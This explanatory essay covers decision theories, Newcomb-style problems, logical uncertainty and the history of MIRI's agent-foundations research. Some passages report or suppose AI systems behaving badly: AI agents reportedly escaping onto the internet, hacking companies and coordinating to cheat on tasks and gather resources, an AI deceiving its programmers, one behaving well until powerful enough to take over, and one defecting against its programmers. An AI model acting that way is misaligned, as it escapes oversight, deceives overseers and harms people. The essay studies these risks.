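# Decision theory and logical uncertainty as preconditions for aligned superintelligence

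## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and logical uncertainty

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among actions given what it believes and wants. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and since 1969 philosophers have tested rival theories on cases where someone else can predict the agent's choice. Logical uncertainty is doubt about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not worked out, such as whether a certain very large number is prime. Standard probability theory does not allow for such doubt, although every real reasoner has it.

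Decision theory and logical uncertainty are both studied in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue ends that are good for people. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) put both subjects on the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in this field. They held that people need certain theoretical insights before they can safely build a superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Other researchers think that the theory can wait, or that its questions need restating. Both camps use the same few concepts and thought experiments.

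### Expected utility

Most decision theories rank actions by expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, one goes through the states the world might be in, multiplies the utility of taking the action in each state by the probability of that state if one takes the action, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

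Here A is the action, the Sᵢ are the possible states, exactly one of which holds, and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in state Sᵢ.

Paul Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, opens with a student's mistaken argument for not studying for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether the result will be a pass or a fail. This ignores the effect of studying on the chance of passing. Suppose a pass is worth 10 units, the effort of studying subtracts 2, and the chance of passing is 90% with study and 40% without. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4.

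The student was trying to argue from dominance. One action dominates another if it is better in every state of the world. Dominance is a reason to prefer an action only if the states do not depend on the choice. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about what "depend" means here.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

The formula above leaves open how to read "the probability of S if A". Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S given that A is true:

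EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ), where P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A)

An EDT agent chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. It evaluates each action A using probabilities conditional on A. These are undefined when P(A) is zero, so the agent leaves out of the comparison any action it is certain it will not take.

News and influence can come apart. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads as well, yet the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an action brings about. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, written A > S and read "if the agent were to do A, S would hold":

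EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Several other versions make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions.

A second notation is common in work on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, borrow it from Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An EDT agent maximises E(V | a), the expected value of the outcome given the act a. A CDT agent maximises E(V | do(a)), where do(a) sets the act to a in the agent's picture of the world, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The two quantities are equal, and the theories agree, if an act correlates with other events only because it causes them, as is the case in most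 everyday choices.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which they disagree, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A being whose power to predict choices the agent has every reason to trust has already made its prediction and left. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and put nothing there if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this.

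| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is measured in dollars. An EDT agent calculates the expected value of each choice conditional on making it. If it takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box.

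A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so it dominates, and the CDT agent does it. A predictor that can follow this reasoning will have left the opaque box empty, so the agent will usually get $1,000.

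The two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability q, an EDT agent prefers one box whenever 1,000,000q is greater than 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, which means q above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and pointed out how low it is.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

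Lewis's title states his main claim. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game looks like this, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

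Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, such as a second run of the same deterministic program on the same input, and both know this. Neither can affect the other, but they are bound to make the same choice. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the copy cooperating. With the payoffs above, cooperation is then worth 3p and defection 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is larger for any p. So the agent defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's choice, so it compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) works through both lines of reasoning with slightly different payoffs.

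A prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself is Newcomb's problem with the copy in the predictor's place. Lewis noted that one way to predict what someone will do is to build a replica of them, put it in a replica of their situation and see what it does. The fellow prisoner is such a replica, whether accurate or not. The problem has the same structure whether the replica chooses before, during or after the agent's choice, as long as the agent's choice has no effect on the replica's. The case is less far-fetched for computer programs than for people, because anyone who has the code can run a second copy.

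### Parfit's hitchhiker and the choice of a policy

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without seeing what the predictor did. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent knows what the predictor did before choosing. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can tell a lie from an honest promise 99% of the time. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once it is safe in the city.

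Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents both keep the money once they reach the city. The CDT agent keeps it because paying can bring no further benefit. The EDT agent already knows that it has arrived, so the news that it had paid would mean only that it was $1,000 poorer. An agent of either kind that understands itself can foresee this while still in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves it there.

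One response is to have the agent choose a policy instead of an action. The agents discussed so far make their observations and then pick the best action given what they have observed. A policy is a mapping from every possible observation to an action, and an agent that has chosen one does whatever it prescribes for the observation it makes. In the hitchhiker's case only one observation matters, "I am in the city", so there are two policies to compare, paying and not paying. Suppose that the driver is as likely to misjudge an honest promise as a false one. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the lift 99% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that promises falsely gets the lift only 1% of the time, and its expected loss is $990,000. Paying is therefore a much better policy, even though the act of paying, considered once the agent is in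 the city, only loses it $1,000.

The two procedures give the same answer in many ordinary problems. They can differ when something, like the driver, responds to what the agent would do in a situation and not only to what it actually does. The number of policies also grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, so evaluating every policy is more a definition of the ideal than a practical method.

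### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 August, proposed what came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives all of the AI's memories and sensory data as an input X and has to return an output. The reader then considers what would follow if S returned Y rather than Z on input X. Any other program that runs S on X would also receive Y, as would any program that runs a logical equivalent of S on X. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with S running somewhere inside it, perhaps in several places at once. The agent picks the output with the best expected results across all the universes it thought possible at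 the start, including those that its observations seem to rule out.

Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, shows how unusual this is. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this fact refuses, because it would give up $100 and get nothing in return. A UDT agent that starts with $100 considers both outcomes of the toss. If its policy is to pay, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. So it pays, even though it knows the coin came up heads.

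Dai's original version of updateless decision theory chose an output separately for each input. A revision Dai posted in February 2010 chooses the entire input-output mapping at once. As *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes it, the agent computes the expected utility EU(f) of every mapping f and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X), where f* is the mapping with the highest expected utility.

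In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out a later proposal, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. It chooses as if it were fixing the result of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336. The displays match because both machines compute the same function, not because one display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It also holds between an agent and its copy, and between an agent and an accurate model of it in a predictor's head. The FDT agent therefore cooperates with its copy, takes one box and pays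 the driver.

An FDT agent does not treat every correlation this way. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The FDT agent does so because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not compute or model anyone's decision.

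UDT and FDT are closely related. Soares and Fallenstein identify two separate ideas in UDT. The agent chooses policies rather than actions, and it treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in many places. FDT is based on the second idea. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, though their 2017 paper uses the simpler version that chooses actions. FDT's equation has the same form as CDT's, except that the do operator acts on the output of the decision procedure instead of the physical act.

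That change introduces a difficult notion, the logical counterfactual. What a fixed procedure returns on a fixed input is a matter of logic, like the sum of two numbers. To evaluate an option that it will in fact reject, the agent has to ask what would be true if the procedure returned something it does not return. This is like asking what else would be different if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Causal graphs do not provide a ready way to answer such questions.

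### Logical uncertainty

Even without such counterfactuals, an agent that reasons about programs needs beliefs about outputs it has not computed. Soares and Fallenstein's MIRI agenda illustrates the problem with a closed box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption that takes a ball from an input chute and sends it out of one of two output chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can be unsure where the ball will emerge. Probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty well, since the probability that the ball leaves by the first output chute is the sum of the probabilities of the possible machines that send it there.

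Suppose instead that this person has the full blueprint. The ball's path now follows from what the person knows, but the machine is so complicated that they still cannot tell where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty. It gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and it requires that if one claim implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. Anyone certain of the blueprint must therefore be certain where the ball will come out. This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. The theory also treats learning as ruling out possible worlds by observation, so it cannot represent learning the answer to a sum by working it out, which rules out no world that was ever possible.

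Logical uncertainty is the condition of a person who has the blueprint but has not worked out everything that follows from it. Real reasoners face it almost all the time, whenever they think about the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. The agent in Dai's post is not logically omniscient, so Dai gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply beliefs about what its choices would lead to, and listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The best-known later attempt to handle it is logical induction, a 2016 method of pricing mathematical claims so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a bounded amount.

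Logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals are different problems, though they are easily confused. A person who has not yet added 6288 and 1048 is logically uncertain about the sum, and doing the addition ends the uncertainty. Someone who knows the sum is 7336 can still consider the logical counterfactual in which it is 7337, but more arithmetic will not help them reason about it.

### Embedded agents, reflective stability and Löb's theorem

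Copies, predictors and unfinished computations cause problems for decision theory because its usual models put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sends in button presses and gets pictures back, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to change, and other things in it can predict, copy or alter her. She has no clean channel of inputs and outputs, is too small to hold a complete model of a world that contains her, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. She can also rework her own parts, but then she must consider whether the reworked Emmy will want what she wants now.

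An agent is reflectively stable if it sees no benefit, by its own standards, in changing its decision procedure or its goals. *Reflective stability*, a definition on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, applies the term to one feature of an agent at a time. An agent is stable in some respect if, when free to rewrite its own code or design a successor, it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in its goal, since a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. An agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold is not stable in how it chooses plans. It would approve of a successor that chooses the same way, but it might equally approve of one that always looks for the best plan, because that successor would probably reach the threshold too.

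A property tiles if it survives from each agent to its successor through a series of self-modifications. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that tiling matters for safety because a system that starts out with a desirable property must also have no motive to remove it later.

One way for an agent to check a successor is to prove that the successor will behave well, and here a theorem of mathematical logic gets in the way. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then the system can prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable in the system", Demski and Garrabrant write it as

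□(□P → P) → □P

The theorem applies to any system, consistent or not, that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. Such a system can prove "if I prove this claim, then it is true" only when it can already prove the claim. For example, a system that could prove "if I prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot contain the general principle that whatever it proves is true, and an agent that relies on such a system cannot use that principle to trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

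## The case for solving these problems before building superintelligence

Soares and Fallenstein wanted researchers to solve several problems before anyone builds a superintelligence, including the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for trusting a successor. Their 2014 agenda rests on the claim that an aligned system takes more theory to design than a misaligned one. If that is right, someone could build a very capable system before the theory needed to make it safe exists. The argument starts from the limits of testing and ends with two things that nobody had, a definition of the best available action and an account of reliable reasoning under logical uncertainty.

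### The limits of testing

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligence to make the evolved radio look trite, because it could carry out plans beyond its programmers' experience and imagination. If so, good behaviour even in extensive tests would not be enough reason to trust it with real power.

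The premise about unforeseen strategies is easier to accept now than it was in 2014. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July 2026. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with a deliberately simple problem. Someone wants a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can make sense of the code, so the only option is to run the program and watch. Some programs of length L print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. Let BB(L) be the longest that any such program runs before its first 0. To be certain that an arbitrary program of length L is safe, one has to watch it print BB(L) 1s. BB(L) is a form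 of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The average testing time across programs of length L also grows faster than any such function, because even if all the other programs are easy to check, averaging only divides BB(L) by an exponential.

That result concerns certainty about arbitrary programs that nobody can read. It does not establish how often a real training process will produce a system that fails late, and engineers usually settle for less than certainty. A similar dispute arose in the comments on *The Problem*, an article about extinction risk that MIRI posted on LessWrong in August 2025. One critic agreed that a setting in which an AI could take over differs from any setting in which people can safely test it, but denied that this alone makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A defender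 of the article asked readers to suppose that 24 things change between the two settings, that early systems give warning of twelve, and that researchers foresee six more. The other six would still be surprises, and a failure in that setting would kill the people who would have learned from it.

The critic thought one had to say which features change and why they matter. On this view, the frightening case is an AI that works against its makers, because whether they notice a problem would then depend closely on whether its takeover would succeed. The argument from testing is strongest for such an AI and much weaker for one that makes honest mistakes.

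### What a formal understanding would require

Soares and Fallenstein want designers to have, besides test results, a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. This would consist of an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until someone has a practical design for a smarter-than-human system, but researchers can work on the problem statement before then, so Soares and Fallenstein proposed starting there.

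The problem is to find the best action available to an agent, given a set of preferences and a description of the agent and the environment it is part of. Ranking the actions by expected utility requires an account of what would happen if the agent took each one. A deterministic agent will take only one of them, so ranking them requires an account of logical counterfactuals.

Conditional probabilities cannot be used to evaluate the actions an agent rejects, because those actions have probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that adding some randomness does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent almost always takes a worse action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had corrupted its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. An EDT agent may rank the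 best action below the worse one because it mistakenly counts the damage as a result of the action rather than a possible cause.

Causal graphs have other defects. CDT needs a graph in which a single node stands for the agent's action, but a real agent is a collection of transistors. Some choices may take more computation than others and risk overheating the machine, and a graph without the transistors may omit this effect. CDT also holds a copy's action fixed while varying the agent's own. Linking the two actions raises the question of what counts as a copy, since another program might run the same algorithm in a different programming language or match the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

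Even with a definition of the best action, a real system could not calculate the consequences of each option and would have to estimate them. One question on the agenda is therefore what would make reasoning under logical uncertainty reliable. No satisfactory answer existed in 2014, two years before logical induction. The standard tools, such as game theory, ordinary probability theory and Bayesian networks, were of limited use because they all assume logical omniscience.

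In their 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein conclude that people who cannot define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice. This is the step in their argument most open to doubt, and they support it mainly with an analogy to chess.

### The chess analogy

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay comparing Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step necessarily follows from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from the position. Even if one player's moves did, the opponent's would not. Poe concluded that only a thinking being, not a mere mechanism, could play chess.

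Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer for chess supplied the idea that Poe lacked. The method is to list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and then to work backwards from those endings. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. This assigns a correct value to every position, even though no move in the game necessarily follows from the one before.

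Nobody can build the full game tree for chess. With about 30 legal moves in each position, three moves by each side already give 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Practical programs look ahead a limited distance and estimate the value of the positions they reach. The full tree defines the value they are estimating. Soares and Fallenstein argue that before anyone understood trees and backtracking, it would have been hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic. They wanted to give general intelligence the kind of theoretical basis that Shannon gave computer chess.

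The analogy supports part of their case. Poe was intelligent and reasoned carefully, but he reached a confident, false conclusion about what machines could do because he lacked a concept. Shannon's definition was also useful long before anyone could run even an approximation of it that played chess at a high level.

The chess analogy carries less weight as an argument about safety. Chess has a complete list of legal moves, an agreed goal and a player who is not a piece on the board. An embedded agent has none of these. That is why its problem needs a definition, but also why the success of chess theory is poor evidence that a definition exists. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge in their 2015 paper that there may be no satisfactory formalisation of logical counterfactuals.

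People trust modern chess programs mainly because they win, not because of the game tree. Winning is good evidence because test games and real games have the same rules. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player in three days, without using any records of human play. The analogy needs a case where tests differ from real use and theory made up for the difference, and chess is not such a case.

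### Capable systems with flawed counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein think a system with a bad decision theory could still be competent enough to be dangerous. Causal reasoning seemed to them powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system, but a system that relied on it could systematically act in undesirable ways even if it otherwise shared human interests. Researchers doing ordinary AI work would then have little reason to fix the flaw before building superintelligence.

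Their 2015 paper describes a case in which an AI agent has become rich by trading stocks. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent would refuse to pay, the researcher would not release the virus, and the agent would lose nothing.

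EDT fails in a different case. The agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent pays because paying implies that there is no scandal, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. Before any message arrives, its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, compared with 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000 for an agent that refuses.

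Both cases use a perfect predictor, but Soares and Fallenstein also describe a prisoner's dilemma between an AI and its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the programmers do whatever they expect the agent to do, an agent that cooperates gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and one that defects gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperation does better whenever the programmers are right more than 75% of the time, but a CDT agent still defects.

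These examples show how an agent can lose by its own standards when others can predict it. Whether people are harmed depends on the agent's goals. If it manages money or negotiates for them, they bear its losses. If its goals are bad, people might even welcome its tendency to give in to blackmail. Many decision theorists do not accept that the CDT agent errs, even when it defects against an exact copy of itself.

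### How Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems

Alignment involves many other problems, and the agenda gives four criteria for deciding which to work on early. A problem should be tractable, meaning concrete enough to allow immediate progress. It should be uncrowded, so the agenda leaves out program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein consider crucial but which already has an active research community. It should be focused, meaning that a solution would help people build aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones. Finally, it should be one that people cannot safely delegate to AI systems.

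Some work is safe to delegate to AI systems. An automated engineer with poor vision could still do sound work on computer vision, and most agents would want better vision anyway. It is less safe to ask a system that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design one that doesn't. Delegation also requires knowing what to ask for. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference could ask an AI system to find better approximations of it, but someone who knows no probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and would have trouble judging the answer. Daniel Dewey, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, later questioned how much this research would help, and researchers still disagree about how much of it AI systems could take over.

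Soares and Fallenstein were sure that few others were working on their problems and thought near-term progress was likely, but they were less sure that the problems could be fully solved. They expected objections on the criterion of focus, because decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research. They replied that progress might help people build any kind of intelligent system, but would make aligned ones significantly easier to design.

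For decision theory, the best support for this reply is their claim that causal reasoning may be good enough for superintelligence. If so, people who care only about capability don't need better counterfactuals. The reply fits logical uncertainty less well, because any capable system has to make good guesses about things it has not worked out. Ordinary AI researchers therefore have every reason to improve those guesses, whether or not they can explain why the guesses are good.

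### Three meanings of "precondition"

The claim that decision theory is a precondition for aligned superintelligence may mean that designers must install the right theory in the system, that they must understand the subject to avoid confusion, or that an agent's decision theory affects whether its values last. People often conflate these claims, although evidence for one may not support another.

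The 2015 paper comes closest to the claim about installation. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences and its way of evaluating counterfactuals, and argue that designers must get both right. But they write that their aim is not to identify practical algorithms directly. They suggest that if the theory proves too hard, a system might work out which decision theory people would have wanted after more thought. Designers would still have to trust the system to make that judgement, and it is unclear whether present decision theory is enough to justify that trust.

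Installing a theory also assumes an AI whose decision procedure someone writes down. In *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an undated older page on its website, MIRI prefers precisely specified decision algorithms, and prefers an equation defining general intelligence to a "poorly-understood code kludge". Today's leading systems are nothing like that equation. In *The Problem*, MIRI describes modern AIs as "grown", because engineers design the learning algorithm but have little insight into the network it produces. The article presents better-understood AI only as a long-term hope.

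The claim about understanding is the main argument of the 2014 agenda, and Demski and Garrabrant defend it most explicitly. They worry that the basic concepts people use to think about agency break down once the agent is part of its world. Developers who still rely on those concepts when they build powerful systems would be in a bad position, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that capability research will clear up the confusion by default. They deny picturing future systems that cause disasters because they are "bad at counterfactuals", and in most cases they don't directly link a research problem to a particular failure. They compare their own work to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

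This claim is more modest than the one about installation, and it is compatible with AI that people train rather than design. It is also harder to test, since it predicts no particular failure. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that evolution built human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of this theory. That is evidence against any claim that intelligence requires the theory. It does not show that alignment can do without it, because evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that want many other things.

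The 2015 paper gives an unusual version of the claim about lasting values. If a CDT agent is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, it would modify itself to cooperate. If it can modify itself only after the copying, it declines. Its preferences stay the same, but its view of what its choice affects changes, so the earlier agent would want to stop the later one from defecting. Demski's *Understanding Trust* puts tiling at the centre of safety for a related reason. The 2014 agenda adds that people may well build a system that then creates a superintelligence, in which case the outcome depends on how the first system reasons about its successors.

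A person can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, someone might think that clear concepts matter a great deal but that no trained system will ever follow a decision theory its makers chose.

### What became of the programme

MIRI no longer runs this programme. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2013 it made agent foundations, the research described in the 2014 agenda, its main focus. From 2017 to 2020 it focused on a new set of projects that involved more engineering.

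In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He was referring to the projects started in that push, though readers sometimes take the remark as a judgment on agent foundations. The agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, though MIRI did not try to expand it. During 2023, MIRI moved towards policy and public communication. The *April 2024 Newsletter* described these as MIRI's top priority, citing growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hope that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development.

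The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI said in that month's newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. Managers considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, but decided against both. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had "eliminated" the team.

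The newsletter praised the team for attempting "one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces today". So the decision weakens the agenda's hope that the problems would be solved in time much more than it weakens the claim that they matter. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein were hopeful that people could understand decision-making well enough before they needed practical solutions. By 2024, according to a footnote in Bourgon's update, Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change of strategy. In another note to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term, and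 that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulation.

MIRI still holds its 2014 premise about testing but now draws a different conclusion from it. *The Problem* argues that no amount of behavioural testing in toy environments can show that a superintelligence is friendly. A theory of intelligence that connected behaviour in training with behaviour in deployment might help in principle, but the field is nowhere near one, and the first real test could be fatal if the theory were wrong. The 2014 agenda called for research to begin as soon as possible, whereas *The Problem* calls for a long delay in building superintelligence. MIRI can easily imagine the technical work taking several generations of researchers.

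The institute's activities have changed accordingly. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it still supported some alignment research but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. In its fundraising post a year later, MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team working to stop the race to superintelligence, and mentioned only a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. By June 2026, the governance team had six new papers accepted for a workshop on technical AI governance, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

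Work on agent foundations continues outside the institute. Scott Garrabrant and others from the team left to pursue it as independent researchers. Demski had no job or funding in August 2024 but had already returned to research, and he has since developed the theory of tiling in *Understanding Trust*.

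## The case for leaving these problems until later, or to AI systems

MIRI closed its agent foundations team because its leaders thought too little time was left. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety in 2017, had doubted the research that year because he thought people could probably align advanced AI without a finished theory of good reasoning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose ideas Dewey drew on, argued that a suitable AI would let people settle questions such as the choice of decision theory after it was built. People could also hand the research itself to AI systems, and by late 2026 there was some evidence about how well that would go.

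### Dewey's 2017 assessment

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case, including most of its complaints about causal decision theory and other existing models of reasoning, but doubted that better models would help the people who build advanced AI.

Dewey gave about 25% credence to the theory applying to early advanced AI systems. After accounting for how few AI researchers supported the work, Dewey put the chance that a mature version would significantly help at about 20%, assuming that people did little other alignment research. But Dewey was also about 75% confident that training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was a more promising approach. If that approach worked, the theory would add little, so Dewey's final estimate was about 10%.

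Dewey's first number was low mainly because he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete description of an ideal agent to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. One such description is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run. If such descriptions were going to help with advanced systems that resembled those of 2017, some should have been useful already.

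The shortage of supporters is weaker evidence, since researchers can overlook good work that comes in an unfamiliar style. Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, and blamed its small following among philosophers on social dynamics and poor communication. Dewey did not explain AI researchers' lack of interest the same way. The experts Open Philanthropy had asked to review several MIRI papers seemed to understand the ones they were unenthusiastic about, and other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to make an AI accept correction, had attracted much more interest.

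The argument for learning from people was that it tolerates error. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. An AI that roughly understands what people want will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, which helps people correct its remaining errors. Dewey also expected that if gaps in theory did cause problems, some would show up in earlier, weaker systems, except in the case of an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

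Dewey still thought some of the work was justified, because few other funders were likely to support it and a 10% chance of significant help was enough. Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence on whether the theory would ever apply.

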